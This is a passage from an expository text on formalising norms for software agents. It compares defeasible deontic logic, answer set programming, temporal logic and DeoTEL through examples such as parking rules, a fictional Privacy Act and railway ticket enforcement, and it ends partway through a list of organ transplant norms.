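Governatori, Rotolo and Silvano Colombo Tosatto use chains in this way in their chapter of Liu, Marra and colleagues' *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021). Their system, defeasible deontic logic, works with theories that have three parts:

- *Facts*, which the program takes as given.
- *Rules*. The conclusion of a strict rule holds whenever its conditions do, while a defeasible rule can lose to a contrary rule. A third kind, the defeater, can block a conclusion but never establish one.
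- A *superiority relation*, which lists which rule wins when two rules conflict.

Some rules establish facts, such as that a van counts as a vehicle. Others establish obligations, and only these can have chains. To prove that q is obligatory when the facts do not settle the matter, the program takes three steps:

1. It finds a defeasible rule that has q in its chain and whose conditions it has already proved.
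2. It checks every earlier link in the chain. Each must be a proven obligation, and the program must also have proved that someone violated it.
3. It examines every rule that could make the opposite of q obligatory. Each of these must either be inapplicable or lose to some applicable rule for q.

### A loading bay

Suppose a town has two parking rules, and the second is superior to the first:

- r1: Do not park in the loading bay. Failing that, pay a €50 fine. Failing that, pay a €100 penalty.
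- r2: If a police officer directs you into the loading bay, park there.

In symbols, r1 is `⇒ₒ ¬park ⊗ fine ⊗ penalty` and r2 is `directed ⇒ₒ park`, where ⇒ₒ marks a defeasible rule that establishes an obligation. The table gives the results for three drivers.

| Facts | Obligations in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The driver does not park in the bay | Do not park | Fulfilled |
| The driver parks, does not pay the fine, and pays the penalty | Do not park; pay the fine; pay the penalty | The first two violated, the third fulfilled |
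| An officer directs the driver into the bay, and the driver parks | Park | Fulfilled |

For the second driver, r2 does not apply because there is no officer, so the program proves the duty not to park. The driver has parked, so the duty to pay the fine follows. The driver has not paid it, so the duty to pay the penalty follows too. The two violated duties remain in the output, unlike in constrained input/output logic.

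For the third driver, r2 applies and overrides r1, so the program cannot prove a duty not to park. The chain stops at its first link, and the driver owes no fine because nobody can violate an obligation that is not in force. If the town only wanted to allow drivers to unload goods in the bay, it could write that exception as a defeater, which would block the prohibition without obliging anyone to park.

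The second step of the procedure requires proof of non-payment. A missing record of payment is not enough, and a driver who has not paid yet may still have time. Governatori and Rotolo therefore add deadlines to chains in an article in Robaldo and van der Torre's *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019). In one of their examples, a customer has to pay an invoice within seven days and, if they don't, has to pay 10% interest within ten days. In another, a customer has to keep a positive balance for thirty days, and if they don't, the bank has to block the account at once. The first customer can pay at any time before the deadline, but the second violates the obligation as soon as the balance stops being positive.

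Times also make it possible to identify impossible compensations. If a guard had to be at the gate at ten o'clock and was not, the guard cannot fulfil a compensatory duty to be there continuously from nine to eleven. The logic replaces such a link with a contradiction and proceeds to the next one.

### Why speed matters

If a theory has no combined obligations such as "help and apologise", a program can compute everything that follows from it in time proportional to its size. The program goes through the basic statements one at a time. If no rule supports a statement, the program marks it as unprovable and deletes every rule that needs it. If a rule has no conditions left to check and no opposing rule can defeat it, the program marks its conclusion as proved and removes that conclusion from the conditions of other rules. The theory only gets smaller, and the program stops when a full pass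 yields nothing new.

This speed matters for a program that has to check its obligations before every move. Doubling the norm base roughly doubles the computation, which is not true of constrained input/output logic. But the logic is fast partly because it can express less. It applies "obligatory" to simple statements, their negations and conjunctions of these, but not to disjunctions, so Smith's duty to fight in the army or perform alternative service cannot be translated directly. The chain "fight ⊗ serve" is not a substitute, because it makes alternative service a remedy for failing to fight.

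### Combining only independent duties

If you break a promise to help a friend, the logic yields a duty to help and a duty to apologise. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo find nothing odd in having both duties. For them, the pragmatic oddity is the single duty to help and apologise for not helping, which nobody could fulfil. They follow Parent and van der Torre's suggestion that duties should be combined (agglomeration) only if neither depends on the other's violation.

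The program can combine two duties if it has proved each of them without first proving that the other was violated. In a chain "help ⊗ apologise", it can derive the duty to apologise only by proving that you did not help, so it cannot combine the two. The same is true if the duty to apologise comes from a separate rule that applies when you do not help.

The dependence can be indirect. Suppose a supplier who breaks a delivery promise counts as unreliable, and unreliable suppliers ought to pay a deposit. The duty to pay the deposit depends on the broken promise through the classification "unreliable", so the program does not combine this duty with the duty to deliver.

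A violation can also remove an obstacle to another obligation. Suppose a shop ought to pay its supplier and ought to publish its prices, but an agreement with the supplier forbids publication, and failure to pay ends the agreement. The duty to publish has its own rule, but the program can prove that duty only after proving that the shop did not pay. A check that searched only for the rule "if you do not pay, publish" would miss this connection.

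Suppose you also insulted your friend last week, and ought to apologise for that whether or not you help her. The program can prove the duty to apologise from the insult before it processes the broken promise. It can therefore correctly conclude that you ought to help and apologise. A simple ban on combining a primary duty with any later duty in its chain would block this conclusion.

The program tests whether a duty is independent of a violation by deleting the violation from the facts, along with any rules that could establish it, and checking whether the duty still follows. It must repeat this test for each part of a combined duty. A list of *n* statements has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so the program tests only those that appear in the rules or that a user asks about. This limit keeps the total time polynomial, although the method in Liu and colleagues' volume is not the fastest possible.

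### Norms as soft constraints

In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and constraints, and a general-purpose solver searches for *answer sets*, which are collections of statements that the rules support and the constraints allow. A hard constraint excludes any answer set that violates it, while a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight of violated constraints at the highest level, then uses lower levels to break ties.

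*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) turns norms into weak constraints. Its programs share a core that guesses, for each act, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints exclude answer sets in which an act is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory act or does a forbidden one. At level 1, a small penalty for every obligation or prohibition prevents the solver from adding unnecessary ones. Each norm adds a penalty at a higher level for answer sets that lack the obligation it creates.

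One of their examples is a parent who has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to help the child has level 3 and the promise has level 2. She cannot do both, so no answer set can make both obligatory. The remaining candidates have these penalties:

| Obligatory | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meet the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
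| Help the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last candidate is best because it has no penalty at level 3. Weights also let several small duties add up, which Horty's definitions do not allow. If three promises have weight 1 each and a conflicting duty at the same level has weight 3, keeping all three promises is as good as fulfilling the other duty.

The encoding avoids Ross's paradox because a duty to mail a letter does not generate a duty to mail it or burn it. A programmer can still state a disjunctive duty by penalizing answer sets in which neither option is obligatory. This handles Smith's case correctly, since if he must fight or serve and must not fight, serving is obligatory in the best answer set. The result is slightly misleading when both options are open. If a guest ought to bring dessert or salad, the program has two best answer sets, each making a different dish obligatory, although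 the guest has no duty to bring either dish in particular.

In the cottage example, the ban on fences and the rule about white fences are separate weak constraints. The programmer has to add the seaside exception to both, or the owner of a permitted fence by the sea would have to paint it white. The results match what the owners ought to do next, but they don't show what an inland owner has done wrong. An answer set cannot contain both a prohibition and the forbidden act, so once the fence is there, the prohibition disappears and only the penalty remains.

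### Constraints that a violation switches off

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, July 2025) proposed a more direct encoding. An obligation is a hard constraint on the possible worlds, and the programmer specifies the conditions that switch it off. The encoding does not use special statements for "obligatory" and "forbidden", or penalties to rank the answer sets.

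For Chisholm's story, the program has one constraint that requires Jones to go unless it is established that he does not. Two more require him to tell his neighbours that he is coming if he goes, and not to tell them if he stays at home. If the facts leave his choices open, there are two acceptable worlds: he goes and tells them, or he stays at home and does not tell them. If he stays at home, only the second remains, so the program correctly requires him not to tell them, and there is no contradiction.

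But he gets no advice about whether to go. Both worlds are acceptable, and the second isn't ranked as worse than the first. The duty to go excludes only worlds that leave open whether he goes. Gupta and colleagues think a person would drop a violated obligation too.

The encoding therefore treats a violation like an exception, which Prakken and Sergot warned against. The rule against eating with one's fingers stops applying when someone serves asparagus, just as the duty to go stops applying when Jones stays at home. A programmer can give informative names to the conditions that stop a rule from applying, as Gupta and colleagues do for a borrowed car that Jones must return by noon. If he returns it at two o'clock because he was ill, the program reports a failure to return it by noon. But if he is late for no reason encoded in the program, there is no answer set. The program therefore cannot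 represent unexcused violations, which are the ones a legal system most needs to describe.

In *deolingo*, Cabalar and Moar describe an extension of the solver clingo that keeps norms after they are violated. It lets an act be both obligatory and forbidden if the facts settle whether the agent does it, because one of the two norms is then already violated. For an inland cottage with a fence, the program derives that the fence is forbidden, that the owner has violated the prohibition and that the fence ought to be white. It also derives a duty to have a fence, since a white fence is a fence. The same unwelcome step occurs in Forrester's murder case, but here it does not make the program inconsistent.

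### Conflicts, explanations and running times

The approaches also differ when two norms conflict and neither has priority.

| Approach | A violated obligation | Two conflicting norms without a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Stays in the output | Neither obligation is in force |
| Hatschka and colleagues, with equal weights | Disappears, leaving a penalty | Two best answer sets, with one obligation each |
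| Gupta and colleagues | Switches off | Two acceptable worlds, if each act switches off the other duty |
| Cabalar and Moar | Stays in the output | No answer set, or a report of the conflict |

The first result is cautious but can mislead. If the town forgot to rank its two parking rules, a driver whom an officer had directed into the bay would have neither a duty to park there nor a duty not to. Sartre's student would have no duty to join or to stay. With equal weights, Hatschka and colleagues' method keeps both of the student's options. But it cannot represent two duties as incomparable, because their levels and weights always make them either ranked or tied.

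An ordinary answer set program may give no result when its rules conflict. Calegari et al., in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning*, found this with rules about a doctor's liability. Standard answer set programming does not rank rules, so they had to write the exception into one of the rules before the solver returned an answer. For debugging a large norm base, the most useful response to a conflict is probably deolingo's optional report, which identifies the act that is both obligatory and forbidden.

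A proof in defeasible deontic logic is an explanation, because a reader can check the rules and earlier lines that each line depends on. Conclusions based on penalties are harder to explain. Explaining to the parent why she need not go to dinner requires comparing the best answer set with the lower-ranked ones. Gupta and colleagues use a solver that produces a tree of reasons, so the report about the late car includes Jones's illness. In deolingo, the programmer can attach ordinary sentences to the rules, so the explanation in the cottage example is that a fence is permitted because the cottage is by the sea.

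Hatschka and colleagues also compared running times, using a version of the video game Pac-Man with rules against eating ghosts. They replaced a supervisor based on defeasible deontic logic with their own encoding and ran 1,000 games. When the rules protected both ghosts, the average running time was 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the earlier supervisor. When they protected only one, it was 6.5 seconds, compared with 9.8. These times are consistent with the theoretical advantage of defeasible deontic logic, which concerns how the amount of computation grows with the size of the norm base. The two supervisors also used different programs and descriptions of the game.

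The choice of logic does not determine the solver either. In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori (2024) wrote the logic's proof procedure as an answer set program and tested it on benchmarks.

Hatschka and colleagues found that even a simple norm can require many constraints, because the programmer has to work out which moves might violate it. To forbid Pac-Man from eating a ghost, they had to cover the positions from which the two could meet. A duty to keep a child dry is harder still, because it may require keeping the child indoors before it rains as well as not pouring water on the child. Hatschka and colleagues suggest adding temporal logic for duties like this.

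## Stating norms in temporal logic

Some duties, like keeping a child dry, depend on the order of events. Computer scientists usually state requirements of this kind in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. A tool called a model checker takes a description of a system and an LTL formula, and checks whether every possible run of the system satisfies the formula. According to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Journal of Applied Logics, 2018), this is by far the most common way to verify systems that are subject to norms. If LTL could express norms, the same tools could check whether a business process or a robot obeys the law.

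### Always, eventually, next and until

An LTL formula is true or false of a *run*, which is an infinite sequence of states. The logic adds four operators to propositional logic:

- XA ("next"): A holds in the next state.
- FA ("eventually"): A holds now or in some later state.
- GA ("always"): A holds now and in every later state.
- A U B ("until"): B holds now or in some later state, and A holds in every state before that.

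For example, G(request → F reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply. Since F here means "eventually" rather than "forbidden", prohibitions below are written O¬A.

Norms relate to time in different ways. A *punctual obligation* requires something in the same state in which its condition holds. A *maintenance obligation* requires an agent to keep something true until a deadline, like the bank customer who has to keep a positive balance for thirty days. An *achievement obligation* requires something at least once before a deadline, like paying an invoice within seven days. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give a formula for the violation of each kind:

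| Kind | Example | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | If the light is red, stop | F(red ∧ ¬stop) |
| Maintenance | If you test positive, stay in quarantine until you test negative | F(positive ∧ (¬negative U ¬quarantine)) |
| Achievement | If you test positive, report it before you test negative | F(positive ∧ (¬report U negative)) |

The second formula is true if someone tests positive and is then out of quarantine before testing negative. The third is true if someone tests positive and then tests negative without having reported. Someone who never tests negative can put off the report forever without violating anything. The negation of each formula describes compliance, which for the red light is G(red → stop).

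### The Privacy Act example

If G(red → stop) is treated as the norm itself, a violation cannot be described consistently, because GA ∧ ¬A is a contradiction. In SDL, a violation is described by OA ∧ ¬A, which is consistent. Once a driver has gone through a red light, G(red → stop) is false of the whole run, whatever the driver does next, so the formula does not distinguish a driver who then stops to help an injured pedestrian from one who drives away.

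Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued with a legal example that LTL may be unsuitable for norms. A fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian law, has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

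A firm without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the firm for collecting it. But the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses the medical collection. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

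Let p be "the firm collects personal information", m "it collects medical information", c "there is a court order" and d "the firm destroys the personal information". The translation into LTL goes as follows:

- A prohibition has to be respected the whole time it is in force, so "p is forbidden" becomes G¬p.
- If permission is the absence of a prohibition, "p is permitted" becomes ¬G¬p, which is equivalent to Fp.
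- With a court order, G¬p and Fp would contradict each other, so the exception has to go into the condition of the prohibition.
- "If p is forbidden and happens anyway" would be G¬p ∧ p, which is never true. Governatori therefore gives the compensation operator ⊗ a temporal meaning: ¬p ⊗ d is true if p never happens, or if p happens at some point and d happens then or later.

The Act then becomes four formulas:

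- N1: ¬c → (¬p ⊗ d)
- N2: c → Fp
- N3: G¬p → G¬m
- N4: Fp → Fm

In the firm's run, p and m hold in the first state, d holds in the second, and c never holds. N1 is true because the firm destroys the personal information after collecting it. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true in the first state because the firm collects personal information, which makes the condition G¬p false. N4 is true there because the firm collects both kinds. The firm collects nothing afterwards, so all four formulas stay true. A model checker would therefore pass this run even though it includes an illegal act.

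### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the problem is in these formulas, not in LTL. N2 and N4 wrongly express "permitted" as "will eventually happen", so N2 means that a firm with a court order will collect personal information, and N4 means that a firm that collects personal information will also collect medical information. N3 is meant to forbid collecting medical information whenever collecting personal information is forbidden, but it places no requirement on a firm that collects personal information despite the prohibition.

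They then sort the runs directly, with one formula for each class:

- *Fully compliant:* G(c ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬m)). At every moment, there is a court order or the firm collects nothing.
- *Weakly compliant:* F(¬c ∧ p) ∧ G((¬c ∧ p) → Fd) ∧ G(¬c → ¬m). The firm illegally collects personal information at least once, but always destroys it eventually, and never illegally collects medical information.
- *Violating:* F(¬c ∧ (m ∨ (p ∧ ¬Fd))). At some point without a court order, the firm collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys.

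Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the firm's run belongs to the third, as the lawyers said it should. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the data. Without one, a firm that has kept the data for twenty years could still turn out to be weakly compliant.

The reply succeeds against N1–N4, but Governatori had already conceded that the example refutes only one way of using LTL and that F is a poor translation of permission. The remaining disagreement is about who does the legal reasoning. Governatori objected that someone who describes the lawful runs must first work out which norms apply and when, and that checking those same runs against the description is then uninformative. The second claim seems too strong, since a formula written for one firm can reveal violations by another. The first claim is correct. Section 3 of the Act refers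 to whatever section 1 permits, but the formulas mention only court orders. If parliament also permitted firms to collect personal information with the person's consent, section 3 would need no amendment, but someone would have to rewrite the conditions on m.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate two questions that were conflated in the dispute: whether an LTL formula can mean "p is obligatory", and whether a formula can pick out the runs that comply with the obligation. They prove that no LTL formula can mean "p is obligatory". If a formula had this meaning and were true of exactly the runs that comply, its negation would mean that p is not obligatory, which is a permission. Every run complies with a permission, because a permission cannot be violated, so the negation would be true of every run. A run that complies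 with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that a permission, too, must be true of every run that complies with it. A defender of LTL could drop this assumption, but would then be using formulas only to mark which runs comply, as Alechina and colleagues do. For a single conditional obligation, G(q → p) is enough to do that.

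Neufeld and colleagues also have a program do the legal reasoning. It goes through every combination of basic facts, uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to find the obligations in force, and lists the combinations that involve a violation. The LTL formula then forbids these combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, but the program has to run only once for each set of norms.

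### A duty and its remedy in one formula

Contrary-to-duty obligations remain a problem even for formulas that only mark compliant runs. For example, the formula G¬murder ∧ G(murder → gentle) expresses full compliance with Forrester's rules, "do not murder" and "if you murder, murder gently". The second half is true in any run without murders, so the formula is equivalent to G¬murder, and the rule about gentleness has no effect.

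The formula could instead allow weak compliance, where an agent may violate a primary obligation but must then fulfil the contrary-to-duty one. But a run without murders also satisfies G(murder → gentle), so this half of the formula alone describes all the acceptable runs, and the ban on murder has no effect. Neufeld and colleagues prove both results for contrary-to-duty obligations in general, with some conditions on the other norms. Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the data is a legal defence, but it does not suit murder, because a gentle murderer would count as compliant, just like someone who kills nobody.

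A single formula can only divide runs into two groups, but a contrary-to-duty obligation requires at least three: runs with no violation, runs with a violation and its remedy, and runs with a violation and no remedy. Alechina and colleagues used three formulas for this reason. But with ten primary obligations and ten remedies, there would be far too many groups to describe one by one.

### One violation formula for each norm

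A more practical method is to write a separate violation formula for each norm and attach a penalty to it. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to Anderson's reduction, which uses a single marker for all violations. With separate formulas, it is possible to tell which obligation someone has broken. *Normative restraining bolts* use these formulas to penalise a learning agent whenever one of them becomes true. The original restraining bolt instead rewarded an agent for satisfying formulas.

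An agent incurs one penalty for breaking a primary obligation and another if it also breaks the contrary-to-duty obligation. It therefore has a reason to respect the first and, after breaking it, still has a reason to respect the second. To allow an exception, the designer can add a formula whose reward cancels the penalty. A formula that begins with F stays true once it becomes true, so the program must reset its check after each violation to detect the next one.

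### DeoTEL

The other method is to extend the logic. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, combine LTL with the logic behind answer set programming and add obligations. In their system, DeoTEL, a state can contain both "q is obligatory" and "q is false". Other rules can then refer to the violation as a fact about that state. As in Cabalar and Moar's deolingo, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden only if the facts settle whether the agent does it.

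DeoTEL represents timed norms with *repeaters*. A repeater is a statement that makes a formula true in the current state and carries over to the next state, until a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it. A maintenance obligation to stay in quarantine repeats "quarantine is obligatory" until the negative test. An achievement obligation to report repeats the conditional "if you report now or the deadline is now, reporting is obligatory". The obligation therefore appears only once, either when the person fulfils it or at the deadline, so a program can count it as one fulfilment or one violation. Under DeoTEL, reporting at the moment of the negative test is just in time, but under the LTL formula it is too late.

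Applying O to a whole temporal formula, such as "you pay by January", creates obligations that nobody imposed. Paying by January implies paying by February, by March and so on, so by the reasoning of Ross's paradox each of these would also be obligatory, and someone who paid once would have fulfilled them all. DeoTEL avoids this, but it makes "A or B is obligatory" equivalent to "A is obligatory or B is obligatory". It therefore cannot represent Smith's duty to fight or perform alternative service unless one of the two is itself obligatory.

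Repeaters also make it easy to end a norm early. If the lockdown ends before the negative test, one rule cancels the obligation to stay in quarantine. Another rule can impose a fine, payable by the end of the month, on anyone who breaks quarantine.

Soldà and colleagues show how to translate DeoTEL into programs for existing solvers such as telingo, which adds temporal operators to answer set programming, but they leave the implementation for later. Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the input. A restricted version, which covers ordinary planning problems, is PSPACE-complete and has a compact translation into LTL. This is consistent with the proof that no LTL formula means "p is obligatory", because the translation adds "p is obligatory" to the states as a further basic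 fact instead of defining it by what happens to p.

### A traffic rule in both systems

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives a contrary-to-duty rule for self-driving cars. The car must always keep 10 metres from the cars ahead and behind, but if the car behind is closer than that, it must slow down to widen the gap ahead. According to NZTA's *Following distance*, New Zealand's road code similarly advises a human driver who is being tailgated to slow down and increase the gap ahead from two seconds to four, so that both drivers have more time to react.

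Let *front* mean that the gap ahead is at least 10 metres, *rear* that the gap behind is at least 10 metres, and *slow* that the driver is slowing down. The penalties are illustrative.

| Norm | Violation formula | Penalty | DeoTEL rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gap ahead | F¬front | 1 | G(O front) |
| Keep the gap behind | F¬rear | 1 | G(O rear) |
| If the car behind is too close, slow down | F(¬rear ∧ ¬slow) | 3 | G((O rear ∧ ¬rear) → O slow) |

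Suppose the gap ahead is always long enough, but another car comes up close behind. The driver does not react at first and then slows down:

| Moment | Car behind | Driver slows down? | Penalty | Obligations in DeoTEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far enough away | No | 0 | *front* and *rear*, both fulfilled |
| 2 | Too close | No | 4 | *front* fulfilled; *rear* and *slow* violated |
| 3 | Too close | Yes | 1 | *front* and *slow* fulfilled; *rear* violated |

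Both methods distinguish all three moments, which a single LTL formula could not do. Under both, the driver is also at fault at moment 3 for a gap that the car behind controls, but this comes from the wording of the rule.

DeoTEL specifies what the driver ought to do at each moment, whereas with violation formulas the driver has to work out which action has the lowest penalty. Exceptions are also simpler in DeoTEL. Suppose a new rule permits smaller gaps in a traffic jam. If the duty to keep the gap is a default, the permission suspends it, so there is no violation and no duty to slow down. With violation formulas, the designer has to add "and there is no traffic jam" to each of the first three formulas, or cancel each penalty separately.

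Penalties are more useful when norms conflict. Suppose a motorway has a minimum speed that a driver would break by slowing down. If breaking the minimum speed has a penalty of 2, the driver should still slow down, because the penalty for not slowing down is 3. In DeoTEL, slowing down would be both obligatory and forbidden, and there would be no solution until the facts determined whether the driver slows down. The designer could avoid this by making one of the norms a default and adding a permission that overrides it, but would first have to notice the conflict.

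## Preventing violations or punishing them

A penalty gives a driver a reason to keep a safe distance, but it cannot stop the driver from getting too close. The designer of a whole system can sometimes prevent violations. A railway that wants passengers to buy tickets can install barriers that open only with a ticket, or it can leave the platform open and send inspectors to fine people who have not paid. The barriers are an example of *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible. The inspections are an example of *regulation*, which leaves violations possible but detects and responds to them. Many computer scientists call regulation "enforcement".

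Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, take the idea of regimentation from a 1993 chapter by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. That chapter treats law, computer systems and many organisations as *normative systems*, meaning sets of interacting agents whose behaviour we can usefully regard as governed by norms. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) used the library regulations at Imperial College to argue that we need deontic logic whenever we must distinguish what ought to be the case from what is. Programmers often avoid the distinction. Logrippo (2007) points out in *Normative Systems* that forbidding a behaviour in computing usually just means that it will not happen. For example, a firewall with a rule against messages from a certain address drops them.

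### Removing transitions or marking states

A *transition system* is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an act. For an act a, let Rₐ be the set of pairs (w, w′) such that doing a in state w leads to state w′. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, write a norm as

C → [a]viol(i).

This means that if C holds, act a always leads to a state in which agent i has committed a violation. The violation marker works like Anderson's V, except that each agent has its own marker. For the railway, C is "the passenger has no ticket" and a is "enter the platform".

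Regimentation removes the arrows that lead to violations:

R′ₐ = Rₐ − {(w, w′) : C holds at w and viol(i) holds at w′}.

A passenger with a ticket can still enter the platform, but a passenger without one cannot.

Regulation leaves every action possible, including violations, but changes what follows a violation. The response may be a fine, a ban or a duty to repair the damage, as in a chain of compensatory obligations. In the simplest version, the designer changes only the agent's payoffs. Suppose obeying a norm is worth 0 to an agent and violating it is worth 1. If the designer reverses these payoffs, the agent can still violate the norm but no longer has any reason to.

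Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre require at least one lawful outcome to be better for the agent than every outcome with a violation. This may not be enough once the agent can no longer reach that lawful outcome. Suppose a traveller can buy a ticket only in town. Travelling with a ticket is worth 2 to her, travelling without one, which breaks the rule, is worth 1, and walking home is worth 0. These values meet the requirement, but if she reaches a country station without a ticket, she will do better by travelling without one than by walking home. The designer therefore has to compare the outcomes that are still open at each moment, as Loewer and Belzer did for obligations.

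### From chess programs to train stations

The same rules can produce different systems depending on how they are enforced. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum compare three ways of organising a chess match. In a chess program, a player cannot move a rook diagonally. With a flawless automatic referee, a player can make the illegal move, perhaps to distract the opponent, but the referee always responds. A human referee may miss the move, so a player who never cheats can earn the opponent's trust.

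*Electronic institutions* are software environments in which agents with different owners can interact under common rules, for instance in an auction. AMELI, a platform for running them, prevents violations as the chess program does. It gives each agent a "governor" program that lets only permitted actions through. This makes the environment safe, but the designer has to know all the possible actions in advance.

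Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, wanted to give agents more freedom. Their programming language allows both methods, and their example is a train station with three rules:

- Being on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary violation.
- Being on a train without a ticket counts as a violation of a special kind, which the system never allows to occur.
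- An ordinary violation leads to a €10 fine.

When an agent tries to do something, the system works out the resulting state and applies the first two rules. If the special violation would occur, the system blocks the act. Otherwise the act goes ahead and the system imposes any fine. A passenger without a ticket can therefore enter the platform and pay €10, but cannot then board a train. Dastani and colleagues prove this in a logic of programs.

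The passenger can still buy a ticket on the platform and board. The system recomputes violations from the current facts after every act, so buying the ticket removes the violation but not the fine. To treat repeat offenders more severely, a designer would have to store past violations separately.

### When no one can violate a norm

If a designer regiments a primary obligation completely, agents can never reach a state that violates it, so any contrary-to-duty obligation that depends on such a violation never applies. In the station program, it would be pointless to add that anyone on a train without a ticket must get off at the next stop. But a rule that anyone on the platform without a ticket must buy one or leave would be useful, because passengers can still enter the platform without one.

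Regimenting every norm, so that none can be violated, would remove the difference between the ideal and the actual that led Jones and Sergot to deontic logic. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum observe that a regimented norm is just a fact for an agent. The designer may still need deontic logic to work out which acts to block, but the agents do not need it to decide what to do after a breach.

But complete regimentation is often impossible because designers can remove only the transitions they control. A car's software can stop it from approaching the car ahead, but it cannot stop the car behind from coming too close, so it still needs the rule about slowing down when this happens. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give the example of a duty to return library books within two weeks. A borrower violates it by doing nothing until the two weeks have passed, and the library cannot stop time from passing.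 An e-book lender can regiment the same duty by making the file expire.

Conflicting norms also cause a problem for regimentation. Suppose a designer regiments both "save the first twin" and "save the second twin" for a rescue robot that can save only one. Regimenting the first norm removes every transition that leaves the first twin in danger, and regimenting the second removes the rest, so the robot can save neither. The designer has to leave at least one norm breakable, and if one twin is easier to save or the norms differ in importance, the robot also needs a way to compare violations.

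### Reasons for and against prevention

Regimentation is simple, requires no inspectors, and works whatever the agents' goals are. This is an advantage in an open system, where the designer cannot inspect or rewrite the agents that join. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum point out that we can usually predict how people will react to a fine or a prison sentence, but software agents come from many developers and may not react in the same way. A ban will not deter an agent that does not try to avoid bans, and most agents would not recognize probation as a warning.

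But regimentation works only if the forbidden act passes through the system. An auction platform can block messages between bidders on its own network, but it cannot stop their owners from making an agreement by telephone. In that case, the platform can only look for suspicious bids afterwards and respond to them.

Prevention can also be worse than the violations it prevents. A postal service could rule out deliveries of damaged parcels by making couriers wait while recipients open each parcel and check the contents. But deliveries would be much slower, and someone would always have to be at home. It is probably better to deliver parcels unchecked and compensate people for the damaged ones.

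Some breaches are justified. A barrier stops a passenger who is rushing to a hospital and has no time to buy a ticket, while an inspector can fine her later or excuse her. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre explain that policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes, but policy makers also make mistakes and cannot foresee every situation. Under regulation, an agent who knows the circumstances can decide that a breach is worth the penalty. This freedom is valuable only if agents use it well, so it is a weak reason to let an unreliable agent do something irreversible.

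Finally, regulation shows which agents are trustworthy. If chess players can cheat, a tournament can admit only those with a good reputation. A record without violations is not evidence of trustworthiness if the chess program made it impossible to break the rules.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose a ticket costs €4, and passengers know how often inspectors catch people without tickets and care only about their average costs. If the probability of being caught is p and the fine is F, travelling without a ticket costs pF on average. To deter it, the railway needs

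pF > 4, or equivalently F > 4/p.

| Share of violations detected | The fine must be more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | €4 |
| 40% | €10 |
| 10% | €40 |
| 5% | €80 |
| 1% | €400 |

The €10 fine in Dastani and colleagues' program would be enough at this ticket price, because the program detects every violation. At a real station, it would be enough only if inspectors caught more than 40% of offenders.

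Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 10% of passengers without tickets but also wrongly fine 2% of those who have paid. Honest passengers then pay 4 + 0.02F on average, and dishonest ones pay 0.10F. Buying a ticket is cheaper only if 0.08F > 4, so the fine must be more than €50 instead of €40. At that level, honest passengers pay on average more than €1 per journey in undeserved fines. If inspectors fined honest passengers as often as dishonest ones, no fine would be large enough.

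A large fine has no effect on an agent that cannot pay it. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum suggest that an institution could require a deposit from each agent that joins. But if the institution can collect only a €20 deposit, it has to detect more than 20% of violations to deter agents from avoiding a €4 payment. When detection is difficult, the institution needs a larger deposit or a different sanction, such as exclusion.

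Very severe penalties may also leave no way to deter further violations after the first, as Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre note. If the railway permanently bans anyone who travels without a ticket, a passenger who expects to be caught has little to lose by also damaging the train. The same problem affects contrary-to-duty obligations. If the law punishes gentle and brutal murders equally, the penalty gives Smith no reason to be gentle once he has decided to kill. The penalty for breaking the primary obligation therefore has to be low enough that a further penalty can be added for breaking the contrary-to-duty obligation.

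### Who checks the inspectors?

Regulation needs additional norms. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum illustrate this with rules for organ transplants:

- *Substantive norm:* the transplant organisation may not use racial data to allocate organs.
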